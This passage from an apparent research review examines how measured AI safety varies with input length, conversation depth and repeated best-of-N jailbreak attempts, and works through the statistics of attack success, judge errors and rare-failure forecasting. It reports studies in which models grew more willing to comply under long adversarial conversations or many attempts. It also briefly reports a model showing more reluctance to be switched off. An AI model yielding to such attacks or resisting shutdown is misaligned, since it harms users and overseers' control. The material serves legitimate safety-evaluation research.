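Suppose the relevant token scores 8 points higher than every filler token. It gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 filler tokens but 9% among 30,000. If it scores 12 points higher, it gets 84% even among 30,000. Adding just one other token with the same score, however, would cut that share almost in half.

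Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a similar pattern in small models that had to retrieve a four-digit code from a text. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the fullest results for long inputs, gave the right code at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler sentences had the same format as the one with the code. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item.

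Neutral filler did almost no harm in that task but a great deal in LongGuard, perhaps because the relevant text is harder to pick out in LongGuard. A question about the code for "river" points to one sentence, whereas a guardrail has to check the whole input for any kind of danger, so an unsafe passage may stand out less from ordinary text. In the six guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as inputs grew longer.

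They also tested whether this mattered by increasing attention to the passage in the 5% of attention units most selective for it. Multiplying it by 2, 4 and 8 raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen units did not help. Because the researchers assigned the dose, the curve is good evidence that attention affects detection. But the gain is small compared with the 22-point improvement when the guardrails were given only the passage.

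Researchers have also concluded from tests with hidden filler that length is harmful by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance still fell by at least 7.9% when 30,000 tokens of filler were hidden from the models. However, the hidden tokens kept their places, which left a long gap in the position numbers that would hardly ever have occurred in training. When Liu hid 32,000 tokens of filler this way, accuracy in the retrieval task fell by 46 points, although the same filler did not reduce accuracy when it was visible. Hiding filler is therefore a poor way to test the effect of length. If the tests of guardrails in LongGuard left the same gap, the 70.2% may understate how well the guardrails detect a passage on its own.

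Length may still matter in other tasks. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59% to 36%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it by less than two percentage points.

Chat models seem to handle plainly harmful requests in long inputs better than guardrails do. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed such requests in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and tested 15 models. The average share of safe responses was 100% without extra context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Most of that decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%, while the other 14 averaged 97%. The researchers counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request, so a model that overlooked the request or did it badly counted as safe. Models refused much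 less often when they had to piece the request together from scattered fragments, though more reasoning effort helped.

### Refusals and lost ability in agents

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a search engine or an email account. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful tasks, and harmless ones for comparison, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In most of their tests, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

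Refusal rates changed so differently across the four models that an average would not describe any of them. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the input approached the limit of its context window.

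GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so it was losing the ability to do the work and had not necessarily become more cautious. A model that has lost track of its task may reply that it cannot help, and a judge model may count this as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The hosting companies' filters could also have contributed, since the researchers could not separate their effects from those of the models.

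If a model refuses a share *r* of harmful tasks and would complete a share *c* of the rest, it completes (1 − *r*) × *c* of all harmful tasks. If we estimate *c* from the harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano should complete 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of harmful tasks without padding and 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%, with 200,000 tokens of padding. The researchers also measured a roughly threefold fall. If only the refusal rate had changed, the model would complete 48%. The estimate assumes that harmful and harmless tasks are equally difficult, but it suggests that lost ability accounts for more of the apparent gain in safety than refusals do.

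Grok 4 Fast shows the opposite problem. Its refusal rate fell, which normally suggests that a model has become more dangerous, but its score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its score on harmful tasks collapsed too.

The total refusal rate also combines refusals at different stages of a task. Hadeliya and colleagues called a refusal immediate if the agent had not yet used a tool and delayed if it had. Suppose an agent is given 100 harmful tasks. In a short context, it refuses 70 immediately. In a long context, it refuses 40 immediately and 30 after several steps. Its refusal rate is 70% both times, but in the long context it begins 30 more tasks and may collect private information or send messages before it stops. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total in the experiment, but that share grew with context length, especially in Grok 4 Fast.

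The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks most often when the padding was fiction, less often with encyclopedia articles on the task's subject, less still with random tokens, and least often with other tasks it was supposed to ignore. This fits Liu's finding that competing text lowers performance the most, although here the lower performance made the agent look safer.

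Position mattered in both studies. The agents lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it separated the task from the work. Guardrails detected unsafe passages better at the beginning or end of an input than in between. In Chen and colleagues' tests on prompts, this advantage grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at about 16,000. The steepness of a length curve can therefore depend on where the experimenter put the important text.

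### Depth of a conversation

Conversations lengthen the input more naturally. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a second copy of each tested model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. The study tested three open models with two opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. Another model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Depth counts the messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth answer and depth 101 is its 51st.

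| Model | Medical: depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Weapons: depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 46% | 28% | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 43% | 22% | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% | 38% | 15% | 100% | 52% | 36% |

For shorter conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives for every message, which produced 2,048 paths by depth 11, and repeated this ten times. For longer ones, they sampled 2,500 single conversations for each model and request. Safe answers became less common from depth 3 or 4, and the decline then slowed.

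These large numbers of conversations do not make up for having only two opening requests. The starting points are also less certain than they look, because each is based on only 20 answers (two first answers in each of ten repetitions). A model that gives 20 safe answers could still fail about 14% of the time.

The judge, Llama Guard 4, may also be unreliable in long conversations. In LongGuard, its detection of unsafe text fell from 55.5% to 7.3% as the text got longer. If it missed more unsafe answers late in a conversation, the true decline was steeper than the table shows. A long hostile conversation could also lead it to label harmless answers unsafe, which would exaggerate the decline.

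Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length caused the decline. As a conversation continues, the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier answers change together. The experimenters set the depth, but the two models wrote the conversation, and each message depended on the ones before it. Conversations that began identically therefore contain different requests by depth 101. For example, a partial answer at depth 5 prompts a follow-up question, which may be easier to answer than the original request.

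Salmani and Lewis checked whether the simulated user became more aggressive as the conversation went on. By the judge's labels, it did not. The share of its messages labelled safe rose, while the model's answers became less safe. This suggests that the conversation history influences the answers, perhaps because a model that has already complied tends to continue. But a message such as "and what comes next?" can look harmless and still pursue the harmful goal, so Salmani and Lewis do not conclude that accumulated context is the sole cause.

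How researchers count failures affects such a curve too. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer can only rise with depth, even if the risk never changes. With a constant 5% risk per answer, 40% of conversations would contain a failure after 10 answers and 92% after 50. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of models that abandon correct answers under pressure, therefore uses the hazard, the risk of a first failure at a given round among conversations that have had none so far:

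*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*)

*T* is the round of the first failure. The hazard can fall while the total number of failures rises. In *TAF-MED* (2026), for example, models were tested with 4,000 three-answer conversations about medical self-treatment, and 71.6% of the conversations contained an unsafe answer. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe answer, 1,565 had their first unsafe answer at the second turn, a hazard of 54%. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 had theirs at the third, a hazard of 17%. The hazard may have fallen because the most vulnerable conversations failed first, or because the second follow-up question was less effective at eliciting unsafe answers than the first.

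Salmani and Lewis scored every answer separately, so the share of safe answers could have risen again after falling. Suppose that a model switches permanently from refusing to complying, with the same risk of switching at each answer. That risk would have to be about 11% for GPT-OSS-20B to go from 100% to 55% safe answers on the weapons request by its sixth answer. Fewer than 1% of conversations would then still be safe at the 51st answer, but the measured figure was 38%. Either the model sometimes returns to refusing or some conversations are much more resistant than others, and the average curve cannot distinguish between these explanations.

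### The same final message after different histories

A researcher can test the effect of conversation history by ending different conversations with the same message. Any difference in the answers must then come from the history. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persistent Personas?* with seven models that played fictional characters such as a vampire. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds with user messages chosen in advance, cut them at ten points and added the same test questions at each point.

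At the start of the dialogue, models told to play a character answered more harmful questions than the same models without a character. As the dialogue grew, they refused more of these questions, and their refusal rate approached that of the models without a character. The researchers think the growing dialogue diluted the instruction to play a character. Dilution can evidently weaken a harmful influence as well as a protective one, so its effect on safety depends on what the context contained at the beginning.

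The test also included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. In dialogues about the character's life, refusals of these questions rose too, so part of the increase there was general reluctance to answer. In dialogues about ordinary tasks, only refusals of harmful questions rose.

Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, kept the length of the conversation nearly constant and changed one fact in it. In one of their 60 pairs, a driver gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres and later asks about entering a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. The last request, the images and the model's earlier replies were the same in both versions. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, supported the plan 64 to 72 percentage points more often when the earlier message made it safe. This sensitivity to history is desirable,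 but a safety test that counted every effect of history as a fault would penalise it.

The same team also merged all of the user's messages into one. Across 16 models, the average share of safe conversations fell from 57.4% to 56.2%, although the changes for individual models ranged from −10.8 to +6.5 points. The number of turns therefore had little consistent effect in these conversations, which had only three or four turns. The comparison slightly favours the merged version, because a model that answers once has only one opportunity to give unsafe advice.

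Other experiments also suggest that the content of the history matters. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), models complied less with an unchanged final request when the researchers reordered or shortened the preceding conversation or inserted a refusal into it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that were supposed to maximise profit in a simulation. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to that goal for 30 steps of their own, but began to abandon it when they took over from a weaker model that had already strayed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far one model's internal state moved away from its usual assistant role. The state moved little during conversations about coding and writing, and much further during conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI.

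In the setting that Salmani and Lewis studied, a researcher could put one fixed harmful request after four histories of 100 messages: an ordinary conversation, a series of refused requests, a series of granted requests, and the same granted requests with the answers replaced by refusals. Shorter versions of each history would show the effect of conversation depth. If ordinary conversation lowered the share of safe answers, the cause would be length or accumulated text. If only the history of granted requests lowered it, the model's own earlier compliance would be the likelier cause. Each model should receive the same histories, including some produced by other models. Otherwise, the models that comply most easily would also have the most harmful histories, and each model's dose would again depend on its own behavior.

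Early answers in a long conversation can lead to harm by changing what the user asks later, and a test with a fixed final message leaves this out. To include it, the researcher could insert a refusal at the third answer in a randomly chosen half of the conversations and let all of them continue freely. The difference between the two halves at depth 101 would measure the whole effect of that refusal, including its effect on the user.

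## Number of attempts at the same request

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Small changes to the request add variation. In *best-of-N* testing, a researcher submits up to *N* variations of a harmful request, each in a new conversation, and counts the request as broken if at least one answer is harmful. The attack success rate after *N* attempts is therefore the share of requests broken, not the share of answers that are harmful.

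Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced the test with 159 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the same year, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. With varied wording, 41% of the requests broke within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For most of the models, the success rate roughly followed a power law:

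−log(attack success rate) = *c* × *N*^(−*d*)

When the success rate is high, the left side of the formula is close to the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models with the highest success rates.

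The experimenters assigned the number of attempts, but this curve can only rise, like the share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer. Every attempt starts afresh, so the 500th attempt at a request has the same chance of success as the first, whereas the examples in a many-shot prompt accumulate in one context and change the answer. More attempts break more requests only by adding chances to succeed, so the rise does not mean that repetition weakens a model. Researchers can learn only from the curve's shape, which depends mainly on how much the requests differ from one another.

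### Why unequal requests produce a power law

Suppose that every attempt at a particular request has the same chance *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that the request is still unbroken after *N* attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt at a request has the same independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, not as a power law. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

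A power law can appear when we average over requests with different values of *p*. In each of the following sets of requests, half of all first attempts succeed:

| Chance of success per attempt | Unbroken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every request | 50% | 0.1% | Practically 0% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 100% for half of the requests, 0% for the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

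The second row is the average of (1 − *p*)^*N* over *p* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*N* + 1). After ten attempts it is 1/11, or about 9%, which is roughly ninety times the share in the first row. As *N* grows, 1/(*N* + 1) approaches a power law with an exponent of 1.

The even spread is a special case of the Beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and *a* = *b* = 1 gives the even spread. The average share of unbroken requests is then

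B(*a*, *b* + *N*) / B(*a*, *b*) ≈ [Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*)] × *N*^(−*a*)

B is the Beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The exponent depends only on *a*. After *N* attempts, most requests with a *p* well above 1/*N* have broken and most with a *p* well below 1/*N* have not. The share of requests with a *p* below 1/*N* is roughly proportional to *N*^(−*a*), so the exponent reflects how common very resistant requests are. Halving the unbroken share takes twice as many attempts if *a* is 1 and about ten times as many if *a* is 0.3.

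The same mixture can make a model seem to grow more resistant. If the requests' chances of breaking are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 50% of requests break at the first attempt, but only 33% of the remaining ones break at the second, 9% at the tenth and 1% at the hundredth. The rate falls because the more vulnerable requests tend to break early and drop out, while each request's chance stays the same. The most vulnerable conversations may have dropped out of the multi-turn tests in the same way.

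When some requests are more likely to succeed than others, adding attempts can also change which model looks safer. Suppose that every attempt against model A has a 10% chance of success, while attempts against model B have a 30% chance on half of the requests and never succeed on the other half. Model A looks safer after one attempt per request, with a success rate of 10% compared with 15% for model B. After ten attempts, the rate is 65% for model A and 49% for model B.

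### Tests on real models

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the attempts that Hughes and colleagues had recorded and data from small models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. As attempts increased, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially for each request and problem, while the average for most models fell as a power law.

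The exponential part is close to a mathematical certainty if the attempts are independent, so the spread of *p* provides a more informative test. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *d* only if the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*d*−1). They then estimated this density from the number of successes for each request and used it to calculate the exponent. The result agreed well with the exponent fitted directly to the curve, though more closely for the mathematics problems than for the harmful requests.

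Unlike the other models, Llama 3 8B had a success rate that rose faster than any power law, even though each request followed the same exponential pattern. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely resistant requests to slow the rise in its average success rate. The theory therefore explains this exception as well as the power laws in the other models.

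The theory also improves forecasts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, fitted a Beta distribution to the results and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts (*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*). Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, was off by 12.0 points.

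The simpler method fails because it assumes that a request with no successes so far will never succeed. A request with a *p* of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99.3% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. Fitting a Beta distribution avoids this error by using the other requests to estimate how many of those with no successes have a small but positive *p*.

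Feng and colleagues also found a reversal like the one between models A and B when they compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate after one attempt had the higher rate after 15. A safety test that tries each request only once can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who has time to try again.

### Exponents that drift

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the exponent changes with the number of attempts, whereas a power law has a constant exponent. It adapts a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes from a trap when random motion carries it over a barrier. A refusal corresponds to staying in the trap, and the height of the barrier differs between requests. In this model, the logarithm of *p* is approximately normally distributed across requests. This distribution contains fewer extremely resistant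 requests than a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls more and more steeply on a logarithmic graph.

Biroli tested open models on up to 400 harmful requests. As attempts increased, the share of requests still unbroken fell, with an exponent that rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts lowers the unbroken share by 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2. A researcher who fitted a power law to the first few attempts would greatly overestimate how many requests remain unbroken after many attempts.

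The trap model was also more accurate when extrapolated well beyond the data. When Biroli fitted it to at most 100 attempts and extrapolated to as many as 10,000, its estimates of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 for two Qwen models, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so Feng and colleagues' good results at 1,000 do not show which distribution is right. Most of Biroli's experiments also varied the requests differently from the earlier studies, and all of them used models with three to nine billion parameters.

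### A change of regime or a small set of requests

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, had reported a different departure from the power law. Under strong attacks on weaker models, the unbroken share fell roughly as

*C* × *N*^(−*ν*) × e^(−*μN*)

The power law dominates at first and the exponential later. The proposed explanation is that a strong attack gives even the most resistant request some minimum chance of succeeding on each attempt. Once the number of attempts, *N*, is well above one divided by that minimum, no request is resistant enough to sustain the power law.

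Biroli attributes the change to the limited number of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and if its *p* is above zero, the average curve must end in an exponential, even if the model and the attack stay the same. Suppose 400 requests have values of *p* spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the hardest has a *p* of about 1/400. After 4,000 attempts, the power law predicts that 0.025% of requests, or a tenth of one request, remain unbroken. But the hardest request has only a 0.004% chance of remaining unbroken, and the expected unbroken share of the set is about 0.00001%.

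A true minimum chance should cause the change at about the same number of attempts in any large set, whereas under the second explanation the change should come later in larger sets, because the hardest request in a sample tends to be harder when the sample is larger. Biroli drew random subsets of the requests and found that the change came later in larger subsets, which is good evidence for the second explanation in that study's data. Halder and colleagues used other attacks, however, and some of those may still give every request a real minimum chance.

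### Requests that never break

In the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted, the success rate approaches 100%, so every request breaks eventually. A plain Beta distribution has the same consequence because it assigns no probability to a *p* of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share *π* of requests can never break:

attack success rate = (1 − *π*) × (1 − [Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*)] × *N*^(−*a*))

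The success rate then levels off at 1 − *π*.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, needed such an extension because many of their requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. The extended model still fitted badly. In one case it predicted a 55% success rate after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67%. Some requests succeeded on almost every attempt and many others very rarely, and a single Beta distribution could not reproduce this pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about longer attacks.

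A request that has never broken may still be breakable, because the rule of thumb for tests without failures allows a *p* of up to 3% after 100 unsuccessful attempts. Biroli therefore treats the *p* of unbroken requests as too low to measure rather than zero.

Suppose that 60% of requests succeed almost immediately. The success rate stays at 60% if the other 40% have a *p* of zero, but if their *p* is 0.1%, it rises to about 64% after 100 attempts per request and almost 100% after 10,000. With 100 requests, a difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance, so a test with 100 attempts per request could not distinguish a model with a real limit from one that nearly always complies eventually.

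### Judge errors that accumulate

The judge has as many chances to make a mistake as the attacker has to succeed. If it wrongly labels a share *f* of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *N* harmless answers is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

| False-positive rate per answer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
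| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to give one to 87% of requests within 400 attempts. Most researchers would consider that error rate excellent if they checked the judge on single answers.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, without changing the wording. The attack success rate was 100% when they counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model that followed detailed scoring instructions. An informal reading by a person gave about 42%. Some of the answers that the first method counted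 as successes were incoherent. The methods also define success differently, so not all of the gap is due to error.

The shape of the curve is not enough to tell whether the successes are real. If *f* differs between requests, for example because some topics contain words that make the judge more likely to report a success, false successes can produce a power law, as real ones can. If *f* is about the same for all requests, every request appears to have at least some minimum chance of breaking, and the curve will end in an exponential.

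Something like this may have happened in part of Biroli's data. The more lenient of two judges labelled 4.4% of answers harmful, but people who checked a sample without seeing the labels agreed with only 14% of the judge's positive labels. About 3.8% of all answers were therefore false positives. If these were spread evenly, 98% of series with no harmful answers would contain a false positive within 100 attempts. With this judge, the hardest request began to dominate the curve for the smaller Qwen model at about 100 attempts. This did not happen within 10,000 attempts with the stricter judge, which labelled 0.3% of the same answers harmful, with about 79% of those labels correct. The apparent change of regime may therefore depend partly on the judge, as well as on the number of requests.

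Checking the positive labels by hand can introduce the opposite error. Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a request once the judge reported a success, and people later reviewed the answers. If a false positive ended a series at attempt 40, the reviewers reclassified the request as unbroken, and it counted as unbroken at 10,000 attempts although nobody had made the other 9,960. This produced plateaus in some models' curves, which Hughes and colleagues warn against reading as limits on the attack. Analysts can avoid this error by resuming the series after each false positive, or by recording only that the request survived 40 attempts.

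A more accurate judge would also help, but its false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.013% per answer to keep false successes below 5% of harmless series after 400 attempts. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, a researcher would need to test the judge on more than 23,000 harmless answers without a single false positive.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

Developers face a related problem when they release a model, because they may test it on a few thousand requests while users will send it billions. The dose is the number of different requests, each of which a user might send only once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for predicting failures at that scale from a much smaller test.

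The method starts from the probability *p* that a request produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value of *p* that only one request in *n* exceeds. In a sample of 1,000 requests, the highest *p* gives a rough estimate of *Q*(1,000). The researchers take the ten highest values, fit a straight line to −log(−log *p*) against log *n*, and extend the line to larger *n*. This amounts to assuming a power law for the most dangerous requests:

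−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*d*)

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three general patterns, and the method assumes the Gumbel pattern.

Suppose that *Q*(100) is one in 100 million and *Q*(1,000) is one in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm halves from 8 to 4, so the method gives 2 for *Q*(10,000) and 1 for *Q*(100,000), or probabilities of 1% and 10%. If the estimate of *Q*(1,000) had been one in 100,000, the forecast for *Q*(100,000) would be about 1%. An error at the edge of a small sample can therefore change the forecast greatly.

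The developer can also calculate the chance of at least one failure when users send each request once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The probability of getting at least one harmful response can be high even if each request is very unlikely to produce one. With 100,000 independent requests that each have a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one is 63%.

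Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest *p* among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. This is a wide margin for a decision about safety, since with a forecast of 1%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The errors tended towards caution, with forecasts too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to −log(−log *p*) for all the requests.

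For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. As with the many-shot prompts, this leaves out other wordings of a harmful answer. In a smaller test, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest *p* would exceed 50%.

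They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, depending on the instructions it had received. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a developer needs a forecast mainly when the small sample contains no clear failure. On questions where no instruction in the sample made the unwanted choice more likely than not, the method's advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

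Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the main risk. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer where the temperature hardly changes, above a thin layer where it drops sharply, so measurements from the upper layer alone would miss the drop.

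A forecast for requests has the same weakness if a different kind of dangerous request is too rare to appear in the test. If one request in 100,000 is of that kind, a sample of 1,000 will contain none of them 99% of the time, while a million requests will contain about ten. The ten highest values in the sample would then come from the wrong group of requests. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would span six.

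The method also assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers who learn from their failures will violate this assumption, and ordinary users who find new uses for a model may too. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast with real requests after release. A developer could then update the sample as use changes and check whether the highest values still follow the predicted line.

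## Reasoning budget and unsafe or wrong answers

Besides repeating a request, developers can spend more computing power on it by letting the model write more reasoning tokens before it answers, which has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse, a pattern they call *inverse scaling*. They tested nine models: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three with open weights, including DeepSeek R1. They found this pattern in simple counting tasks and logic puzzles, and they reported that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance to be switched off when it reasoned for longer.

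Reasoning length is harder to assign than the number of examples or attempts, because the model determines when its reasoning ends. Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways, and on several tasks the two methods produced different curves.

### Requested budgets and natural length

In the first design, the researchers asked for a certain amount of reasoning. They instructed the Claude and open-weight models to use a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, adding a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" and the order "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For the OpenAI models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They asked each model every question three times at each budget, then plotted its average accuracy at each budget against the average number of tokens it wrote.

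Every point on this curve covers the same questions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain a decline. But Gema and colleagues describe the correlation between the requested budget and the actual reasoning length as modest.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they can encourage patients to exercise but cannot make them do it. They can estimate the effect of exercise by dividing the difference in health between encouraged and other patients by the difference in how much the two groups exercised. Similarly, if a larger budget added 2,000 tokens on average and lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points, the estimated effect would be a loss of 3 points per 1,000 tokens. This method works only if the budget affects accuracy solely through the number of tokens used. An instruction to use every token might also make a model pad its reasoning or look for complications that aren't there,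 and the estimate would then combine those effects with the effect of length.

The starting point of the curve has a larger confound. To get answers without reasoning, the researchers switched off the reasoning mode or filled in an empty reasoning section, and told the Claude models not to think. A drop between this point and the first budget could therefore come from the change in mode or instructions as well as the change in reasoning length.

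In the second design, the instructions mention no budget. The model answers each question five times, and the researchers rank the five answers from shortest to longest, then average the accuracy at each rank over all questions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models reason for longer on harder problems, but here each rank contains one answer to every question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot produce the slope in accuracy across ranks.

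However, the model still determines the length of its reasoning. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of making an early mistake on any attempt. After a mistake, it always writes more than it otherwise would, because it tries to correct the mistake. It gets 50% of its answers wrong after an early mistake and 5% wrong otherwise.

| Rank by length | Answers with an early mistake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
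| Shortest | 0.03% | 95.0% |
| Second | 0.7% | 94.7% |
| Third | 5.8% | 92.4% |
| Fourth | 26% | 83.2% |
| Longest | 67% | 64.7% |

In this example, accuracy falls by 30 points even though length does no harm. Real models may well behave like this. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes earlier findings that models lengthen their reasoning mainly by revising what they have written, and that the number of times they write "Wait" grows in proportion to length.

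### Counting with distractors

The counting questions are trivial. For example, the user says they have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or fragments of program code, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. There were 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. Accuracy fell when the model was told to use a full token budget, when it was told it need not use the whole budget, and when it reasoned at its natural length. The instruction to use every token therefore cannot be the only reason for the decline. Since the three methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly good evidence that longer reasoning caused some of Claude's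 errors on this task.

DeepSeek R1 had the steepest curve in the experiment, but only when answer length varied naturally. With five mathematical distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% in the shortest answers to 30% in the longest. Accuracy showed no clear trend across requested reasoning budgets. If length itself caused the drop, requesting more reasoning should also have lowered accuracy somewhat, unless the requests barely changed the length. R1's long answers may be mostly a sign that it had already gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to 100% in both designs.

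The content of the distractors also mattered. Statements about philosophy, cognitive biases or the alignment of language models lowered accuracy by two points at most. Accuracy also did not clearly decline on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, one of them with easy distractors, although the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these. Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to bring out failures that existing tests had missed, so their results cannot show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use.

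*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same method of ranking five answers by length. Without distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on two others. With distractors, they were less accurate on all four. Because the researchers assigned the distractors, the distractors probably caused the change in the slope of accuracy against length. They may have done this by making early mistakes more common, in which case length would still be only a symptom of those mistakes.

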